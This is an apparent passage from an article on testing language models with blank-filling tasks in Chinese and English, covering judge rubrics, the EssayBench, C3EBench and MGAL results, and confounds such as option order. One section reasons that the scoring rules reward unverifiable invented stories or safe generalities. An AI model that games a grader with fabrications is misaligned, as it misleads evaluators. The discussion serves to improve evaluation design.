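> A country that cannot make a part has to pay whatever the seller asks. In 1987 a cotton mill in Ningbo needed a new gearbox for an imported loom, and the foreign supplier wanted as much as the mill paid two hundred workers in a year. The mill's engineers took the old gearbox apart and built a better one, and the mill never bought another abroad.

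The third tells a real one, which Xinmin Weekly's *长江清洁能源走廊* (2021), an editorial on hydropower along the Yangtze, reports:

> The Three Gorges dam needed the largest generators in the world at the time, which China could not make. China imported the first ones, built the next ones with foreign companies, and finally made them on its own.

The first fill doesn't fit the sentence after the blank, while the other two each supply a story for that sentence to refer to. The gearbox story leads more naturally into the passage about foreign pressure, because the supplier in it abuses its position. The generator story suits a different phrase after the blank, about China's move "from imitation to innovation".

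### How the rules would mark them

The model judge scores each answer out of 10 by comparing it with the original passage, which is set at 6. Its instructions list four criteria: whether the meaning fits the context, whether the sentences connect, whether the language is correct, and whether the answer improves on the original or introduces errors. Factual accuracy is not one of the criteria.

The guidelines for human raters set the original's score at 4 out of 5 and require raters to check any factual content. An answer with a false date, a misquotation or a mistake about published facts must score below 3. Error-free answers score higher for richer content, including fitting quotations from speeches and poems.

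No judge or rater has marked the three fills, but the wording of the rules suggests roughly these marks:

| Fill | Model judge | Human rater |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4–5, or 3 at most if the missing story counts as a break in logic | 3, or 2 if the missing story counts as an inconsistency |
| Invented story | About 6 | 4 if the rater believes it, 2 if not |
| Real story | About 6 | 4, or 2 if a detail is wrong |

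For the judge, telling a story pays whether or not it is true, unless the judge happens to know better and counts the falsehood as an error. For a human rater, it is a gamble. If *p* is the probability that the rater finds nothing wrong with the facts, a story earns on average

$$4p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + 2p$$

which beats the 3 for the general fill only when *p* is above one half. A cautious model would then write generalities, even though the context plainly asks for a story.

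The rule about facts also favours stories that nobody can check. A rater could neither confirm nor refute a story about an unnamed cotton mill in Ningbo, and might accept it. Naming the mill would make the story seem richer but easier to refute. Specific details are also a risk in true stories. The main generators at the Three Gorges have a capacity of 700 megawatts each, and those at Baihetan 1,000. A model that mixed up the two figures would drop from 4 to 2, the same mark as for inventing the whole story.

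Quotations are riskier still. Xi's remark about begging for technology would suit the blank, and a rater could reward it as a fitting citation. But if a word or the occasion were wrong, it would count as a factual error, and misrepresenting a national leader is an automatic 1 under the guidelines.

The raters can look things up, but the models have no search engine. The original passage isn't checked, because it gets a 4 by definition, whether or not the bearing story is accurate. If it were rated, the guidelines would arguably also penalise it for repeated content, since the lesson about self-reliance comes back in part four.

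The strictest human rater would give both the general fill and the invented story 2 points, though the general fill ignores the sentence after the blank and the invented story responds to it well but makes up a mill. A tester who wants to measure context use should therefore give two marks, one for fit and one for truth. The recoverable rows of the first table can serve as the checklist for fit, which asks for a story, about depending on foreign suppliers, that supports the claim about competition between countries. The two story fills would pass, and the general fill would fail on the most important point.

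### A missing step in an argument

In Marta's story, the closed bridge and the sore knees rule out most wrong answers. No such detail in the essay rules out a bearing, a gearbox or a generator. Instead, the answer has to fit the missing passage's role in the argument.

Chinese schools teach that an argument consists of a claim (论点), evidence (论据) and the reasoning that connects them (论证). The writer gives evidence before the blank that innovation has made China proud and successful, then says after it that foreign countries have China by the throat. The missing text has to connect these points by showing how a country suffers when it lacks its own technology.

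A model that misses this turn could write about China's high-speed trains instead. The passage could be fluent and true, and it would support the essay's main claim and give the next sentence a story to refer to. But the reader would go from a triumph to "many more stories like this" and then to a stranglehold, without learning how the triumph and the stranglehold are related. A judge could easily miss the mistake because the passage doesn't contradict anything.

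A blank in an argument tests whether the model recognises what the surrounding claims still need, whereas a blank in a story mostly tests whether it keeps track of facts and works out what must have happened. Many different examples can fill a blank in an argument, so overlap with the original is an especially poor measure of the model's answer.

Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2025 benchmark *EssayBench*, expecting logical structure and persuasive rhetoric from an argumentative essay, and plot and character voice from a narrative one. They collected 728 Chinese essay prompts from chatbot users and school examinations and had 15 models write the essays. GPT-4o marked the essays using a different set of questions for each genre. Each level of qualities, from basic to advanced, counted three times as much as the one before.

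Some prompts gave only a genre and a topic. Others added demands, such as a length or a historical example that the essay must include. These are the average scores of the 15 models, out of 100:

| Genre | Genre and topic only | With further demands |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Expository | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Narrative | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Descriptive | 67.3 | 65.9 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that models are better at argumentative and expository essays, which depend on clear structure, than at narrative and descriptive ones, which call for imagination and feeling. The gaps are small, and the scores may not be comparable across genres, because the judge answered different questions for each. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

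The two columns are more relevant to blank-filling. Gao and colleagues report that models do better when a prompt makes further demands, but on average only the argumentative and expository essays got better, while stories and descriptions got slightly worse. One possible reason is that a demand such as "include a historical example" specifies the step the argument needs. At the blank in the innovation essay, the model has to work out the step itself. But the difference is only 2.4 points, and the two sets of prompts were on different topics.

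A model can also do well at writing whole arguments by giving every essay the same plan, with a claim, an example and a lesson. The missing passage in the innovation essay follows this plan, so a model could get its structure right without using the surrounding text.

### Checking this blank for context use

A tester can check whether the model used the sentence "There are many more stories like this" by deleting it and leaving everything else alone. A model that relied on the sentence should now tell a story less often. Answers vary, so the tester needs perhaps twenty from each version. If 18 of the 20 answers to the original essay contain a story and 17 of the 20 new ones do, the model was probably telling stories out of habit, or because the rest of the essay suggested one.

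In another version, the tester keeps the sentence, changes the passage after it to one about scientists who gave up well-paid jobs abroad to work in China, and removes the later references to foreign restrictions. The missing story should now be about someone who came home. A model that still writes about an overpriced foreign part is following what such essays usually say, or reproducing the published essay from its training data.

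## The same documents in English and Chinese

The essay on innovation has no English counterpart, so a model's score on it cannot be compared with a score in English. To find out whether a model fills blanks better in one language, a tester needs the same content, equally hard blanks and the same amount of context in both. The text should also have appeared equally often in the model's training data in each language, and the judge must be equally reliable in both.

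Translating an article preserves its content but can make a blank easier to guess from its sentence alone. In Chinese, "Marta sold the van and bought a ___" becomes 玛尔塔卖掉了货车，买了一辆___. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and 辆 is used for wheeled vehicles. A donkey would need 头 and a boat 条 or 艘, so the Chinese sentence rules out both answers, which the English sentence allows. The tester can fix this by including the measure word in the Chinese blank and "a" in the English one.

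Most models have trained on much more English than Chinese, which makes their raw scores in the two languages harder to compare. Comparing context gains instead removes part of the problem. Suppose a model correctly fills 70% of the English blanks when it sees the whole article and 40% when it sees only the nearest sentence, and its Chinese scores are 55% and 25%. It gains 30 points in each language, so its lower Chinese score probably has little to do with how it uses the rest of the article.

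### Two sets of different texts

Feng and colleagues' test, C3EBench, has gap-filling items in both languages, but the English and Chinese items come from different sources and are not translations of each other.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 150 |
| Average length of the surrounding text | 2,037 | 952 |
| Average length of the missing passage | 422 | 409 |
| Context for each missing unit | 4.8 | 2.3 |
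| Share of the text that is missing | 17% | 30% |

The paper gives lengths in "tokens/characters", presumably tokens for English and characters for Chinese. The two units are not comparable, but the ratios in the last two rows do not depend on them. For each unit of missing text, a model has about twice as much context in Chinese as in English.

The instructions also differ. The English instruction is the same length for every item, while the Chinese one varies from 33 to 60 characters, so it may give the model information about the particular text.

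More context does not necessarily make the Chinese items easier, since the amount of context had almost no relation to the scores in *HoWToBench*. Feng and colleagues report one score per model for both languages together, and they also combine the languages when they check the judge against people. Their results therefore cannot show whether models fill gaps better in Chinese or in English.

### One report in six languages

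United Nations reports allow a closer comparison, because the organisation publishes them in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. *MGAL*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started with about 70,000 reports and kept the roughly 4,000 in which every language version has the same numbered paragraphs and the same number of sentences in each paragraph. A tester can therefore remove the second sentence of paragraph 22 from both the English and the Chinese version and know that the two sentences mean the same thing.

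The reports have between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Two of the tasks are blank-filling tests, one with answer options and one without.

For the sentence task, GPT-4 picked important sentences from the beginning, middle and end of each report, and the researchers removed nine from reports of up to 16,000 tokens and twelve from longer ones. The tested model gets the report with numbered blanks, followed by a list of the removed sentences and one distractor, or two for longer reports. GPT-4 wrote the distractors by changing details. As in *SCDE* and *CMRC 2019*, all the blanks share one pool of options, so most of the wrong options for one blank are right for another.

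For the paragraph task, the researchers removed six or nine paragraphs from a report, and the model had to write each one in at least two or three sentences. In both tasks, two people had to approve every item. The researchers kept 420 of 800 candidates for the sentence task and 420 of 500 for the paragraph task, mostly rejecting blanks to balance their positions and roles in the text. No one tested whether readers could fill the blanks.

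### Sentence scores against chance

The researchers tested twelve models from 2025, all well behind today's best, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. Averaged over the six languages, the models filled 21.07% of the sentence blanks correctly. Mistral-Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came first with 32.35%, ahead of GPT-5 with 30.62%. Kimi K2 came last with 12.00%.

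Random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten options and 7% with fourteen. The average model scored well above chance, but Kimi K2 scored only slightly above it. The instruction did not say that each sentence could be used only once, but a model that answered A for every blank would do no better than chance.

The models also left many blanks unanswered, and these count as wrong. The researchers break the errors down in figures that match the English scores:

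| Model | Correct | No answer | Real sentence, wrong blank | Distractor | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 8.2% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9% | 14.7% | 22.4% | 10.1% | 62% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 47.3% | 24.1% | 21.7% | 7.0% | 62% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 40.6% | 4.3% | 40.3% | 14.8% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.5% | 31.1% | 34.5% | 9.0% | 37% |
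| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1% | 16.9% | 44.8% | 14.2% | 29% |
| Average of all 12 | 37.8% | 17.9% | 35.2% | 9.2% | 46% |

The last column overstates the models' accuracy if they skipped the hardest blanks. Still, Claude and Gemma score almost the same when unanswered blanks count as wrong, while Claude is eight points ahead on the blanks they answered.

The researchers' limit on answer length probably did not cause the omissions. The models had to answer in order, so the limit would have cut off the last blanks, but the models skipped the early ones most often.

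Nobody has measured how well a good reader does on this test. People filled 87% of the blanks correctly in *SCDE* and 95% in *CMRC 2019*, but those passages were far shorter.

### A gap too large for reading ability

The English average of 37.8% is far above the six-language average, so scores in the other languages must be much lower on average. These are the results of six models in English and Chinese, with paragraph scores in ROUGE-L, out of 100.

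| Model | Sentences, English | Sentences, Chinese | Paragraphs, English | Paragraphs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 47.3% | 14.6% | 19.7 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 40.6% | 21.9% | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.8% | 11.4% | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 13.8% | 18.2 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 8.3% | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1% | 13.5% | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| Average | 35.8% | 13.9% | 18.1 | 14.9 |

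The sentence scores for Chinese are only a little above chance, and Kimi K2's is within the range of chance. GLM-4.5 would be an exception, with reported scores of 34.8% in English and 33.2% in Chinese, but the Chinese score is inconsistent with the model's six-language average of 14.79%, which implies about 10%.

These figures probably do not mainly measure how well the models read Chinese. Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from Chinese companies. Doubao's scores in the five languages other than English are also close, between 13.1% and 14.6%, although Spanish and Chinese have little in common.

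The models had much less trouble with Chinese in another task, which asks four-option questions about single paragraphs of such reports. GPT-5 scored 81.3% in English and 78.3% in Chinese, and Gemma scored 72.3% and 66.9%. Mistral-Small's score fell more, from 74.8% to 60.4%.

A fault in the set-up more likely explains much of the gap. Some models may have left far more blanks unanswered outside English, which an error breakdown for each language would show. Wrong answer keys for every language but English can't be the cause, because Mistral-Small scored 42.9% in Spanish and 42.6% in French, slightly more than in English. Another sign of trouble is that, on questions about two paragraphs, Qwen3-30B's six scores by language average 54.5%, while the main results give it 71.1%.

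Part of the gap may be real. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same long-text tasks in 26 languages, mostly finding or combining pieces of information. According to PPC Land's *Polish emerges as top language in multilingual AI benchmark testing*, Polish came first at the two longest text lengths with 88%, English was sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese did surprisingly badly. Polish has far less text on the web than English or Chinese, so the amount of training text cannot fully explain these results.

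The gap between languages can also grow with the length of the text. Models scored 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest when the texts had 8,000 tokens, and 34 points higher at 128,000. So a fair comparison between two languages at one length may not hold at another.

### Where the blank stands

The account of position in *MGAL* is inconsistent. The introduction says that errors in the sentence task are most common for early blanks and become rarer towards the end. The results section says that most models did best in the middle of the report. But the detailed scores show that eight of the twelve models did best in the first third, four in the middle and none at the end. These are the averages of all twelve, over all six languages:

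| Part of the report | First part of the paragraph | Middle of the paragraph | End of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 28.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Middle | 24.2% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| End | 18.4% | 18.4% | 16.6% |

The lower left average includes a score of 2.31% for Grok 4, which is probably a misprint for about 23%. Correcting it would raise the average to 20.1%. With that correction, the models did best on sentences that open a paragraph and worst on those that close one in every part of the report. Wyatt and colleagues also found that the last sentence of a short text was the hardest to restore. An opening sentence introduces the paragraph's topic, so the sentences after it give many clues to it.

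The models skipped early blanks most often but still did best on them, so they must have been more accurate on the early blanks they answered. The researchers attribute the omissions to distance, since the instruction and the options come after the whole report. To test this, they moved the instruction to just after the first part of the report or into the middle, without changing the blanks or the options. The models then skipped fewer blanks near the instruction and filled them more accurately, but their accuracy fell on blanks further away.

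This is good evidence that a model's score depends on where the tester puts the question, so a tester comparing languages should keep the instruction in the same place in every version. It may also help to put the options near each blank, or to ask about one blank at a time.

Position has a different effect when a model has to look up a fact. *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (2025) reports that models did worst when the fact was in the middle of the text and when it was in a language outside the English language family. The effect of position can differ between the two tasks because a looked-up fact may be the only evidence for an answer, while a missing sentence usually has evidence right beside it, wherever it is in the report.

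### The order of the options

The researchers also moved the most confusing distractors within the list of options. Accuracy was 0.16 with these distractors at the start, 0.21 in the middle and 0.24 at the end. They had already noticed that models chose A and B much more often than later letters, and often gave the same letter for several blanks.

A preference for early letters alone could produce a difference of this size. With ten options, a model that always answers A gets no blanks right if the distractor is A, and one in nine (11%) if it is J. Another possibility is that models choose a distractor when they read it before the true sentence it resembles.

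The main results use the most favourable order, with the distractors at the end. Anyone who noticed this could ignore the last one or two options. Shuffling the list separately for each report, and using the same order in English and Chinese, would remove both problems.

### Connectives, repeated names and missing neighbours

The researchers conclude that models choose sentences by surface cues, such as a "however" or a repeated country name, instead of by each sentence's role in its paragraph. They say this happens when several neighbouring sentences are about the same people and subjects, a situation they call local semantic crowding.

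In one example, a report opens with the statement that a United Nations working group met from 7 to 18 April 2008. The correct next sentence is that the group adopted its report on Algeria at its 15th meeting, on 16 April. Many models instead chose a sentence placing the review of Algeria at the 11th meeting, on 14 April. The researchers attribute this choice to the repeated names and years, but both sentences repeat the same names, and the models' choice is at least as natural because the review came before the adoption.

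A paragraph on human rights is a more convincing example. It first describes cooperation within countries and, after the blank, lists examples such as the Council of Europe. The missing sentence connects the two by saying that regional initiatives are becoming more common. Most models instead chose the list of examples, which makes no sense without the sentence before it.

The options contain only removed sentences and distractors, so the list of examples must have been missing too. The models faced two blanks in a row, without the clue that would have identified the first missing sentence. To test whether models recognise a sentence's role, testers should remove sentences that are not next to each other.

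A third example seems impossible to solve. The blank opens a paragraph on HIV policy, and the right answer describes a mission to China. Most models chose a sentence about a programme in four African countries, which belongs later in the same paragraph. Both sentences describe the same kind of work, and the text around the blank gives no reason to put China first.

To count each kind of fault, the researchers took the blanks that more than half of the models got wrong and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 sort the errors, with people checking the results. Most were classed as sentences that did not fill the role the paragraph needed. But the two judges had the right answers, and their instructions gave this category priority over surface cues, so the count is weak evidence about why the models erred. The researchers could test the effect of surface cues directly by deleting "however" from a tempting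 wrong sentence, or adding it to another, and seeing whether the models' choices change.

### Writing the missing paragraph

In the paragraph task, ROUGE-L scores averaged 15.08 across all models and languages, and Grok 4 scored highest at 19.90. Like all overlap metrics, ROUGE-L is a weak measure of quality, and it is even weaker for measuring differences between languages.

The Chinese scores depend on whether the program compares characters or words, and the researchers do not say which it compared. For example, 自行车 (bicycle) and 三轮车 (tricycle) share one of their three characters but no word. The Russian scores show how much such choices might matter. Ten models' paragraphs scored between 17 and 26 in Spanish but between 3 and 4 in Russian, although GPT-5 answered 77.5% of the questions about single paragraphs correctly in Russian. The program probably handled Russian words badly.

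The researchers also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 score the paragraphs. The models received the original paragraph and the ones before and after it, and gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities. People scored the English and Chinese paragraphs by the same rules.

| Quality, out of 20 | Model judges, six languages | People, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the topic and claims of the original | 4.68 | 5.00 |
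| Connecting with the paragraphs on either side | 10.90 | 11.70 |
| Getting names, dates and events right | 4.93 | 5.39 |
| Following the instruction | 5.70 | 5.72 |
| Using the right format | 19.95 | 19.90 |

The totals, about 46 and 48 out of 100, include full marks for format on nearly every answer. Without format, the models earned about a third of the available points. The researchers describe the typical fault as fluent text that departs from the facts, such as a paragraph saying that a policy is already in force when the report only recommends it. Some of the lost points may have been unavoidable, since an original paragraph in such a report often contains names and dates that nobody could infer.

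The researchers report a correlation of 0.871 between the model judges and people, but they calculated it from the average scores for each quality, so it mostly reflects that both gave high marks for format and low marks for the topic. Across the twelve models, the judges' total scores and people's total scores have a correlation of only about 0.43. People ranked DeepSeek V3.1 first, and the judges ranked it eighth. The judges ranked Gemini and Grok, which are two of the three judges, first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. The judges' marks for Qwen3-30B and Mistral-Small are identical on every quality, which looks like a copying mistake.

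Some of the disagreement between the judges and people may arise because the judges' totals cover six languages and the human totals cover only English and Chinese. The human marks for these two languages are combined into one figure, so it is not possible to tell from them whether the judges were equally reliable in both.

### Removing the report

On the questions about single paragraphs, the twelve models answered 73% correctly when given the report and 31% without it. Guessing would get 25%, so most of their lead over chance came from the report.

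The questions that models could still answer without the report were mostly about common knowledge. One question is about a date in a paragraph that mentions the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, and someone who knows the name can choose 2030 without reading the report. Without the report, a model gave 2030 as the start of an initiative that began in 2016, and answered that there were "many" obstacles where the report named two.

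The researchers did not do this for either of the blank-filling tasks, and they did not separate the languages, so *MGAL* provides no context gain for a blank in English or Chinese. The blanks may not need a long text. When GPT-5 and Gemini sorted the errors, they read only the paragraph with the blank and the two next to it, so the researchers evidently thought that was enough to choose between the sentences. Giving the tested models the same three paragraphs instead of the whole report would show whether the other 30,000 or so tokens help or only make the task harder.

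### What translation cannot equalise

Matching the sentences removes the largest differences between C3EBench's two halves, but others remain. Most United Nations reports are drafted in English and then translated. Choosing reports with the same number of sentences in every language also favours translations that follow the original closely. A Chinese writer would often combine or divide the sentences differently, so a score on these reports is weak evidence of how well a model handles a text like the innovation essay.

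The reports are also public, and developers of translation software have long used them as training data. A report may appear many times in a model's training data in English and rarely in Chinese, or the model may have memorized the English version and translate the missing sentence. In the paragraph task, Grok 4 scored 28.8 in English and 15.9 in Chinese, a far wider gap than any in the table above. Memorization of the English reports could explain this gap, although Grok also did well in Spanish and French. Searching for long runs of identical words would help test this.

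*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2026) describes MLRBench, a different kind of test with parallel versions in seven languages, designed to keep its answers from leaking into training data. The model tested did worse in languages with less training text, especially when it had to combine several facts or notice that something was missing. In multilingual settings, it effectively used less than 30% of the context length it was supposed to handle.

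A blank-filling test could use articles written half in Chinese and half in English, with each translated into the other language. If a model does better in English on both halves, the direction of translation is not the cause. If it does better on whichever version is the original, the test is measuring the quality of the translations. People who read each language should fill the same blanks, since a clue preserved in translation may still be harder to notice.
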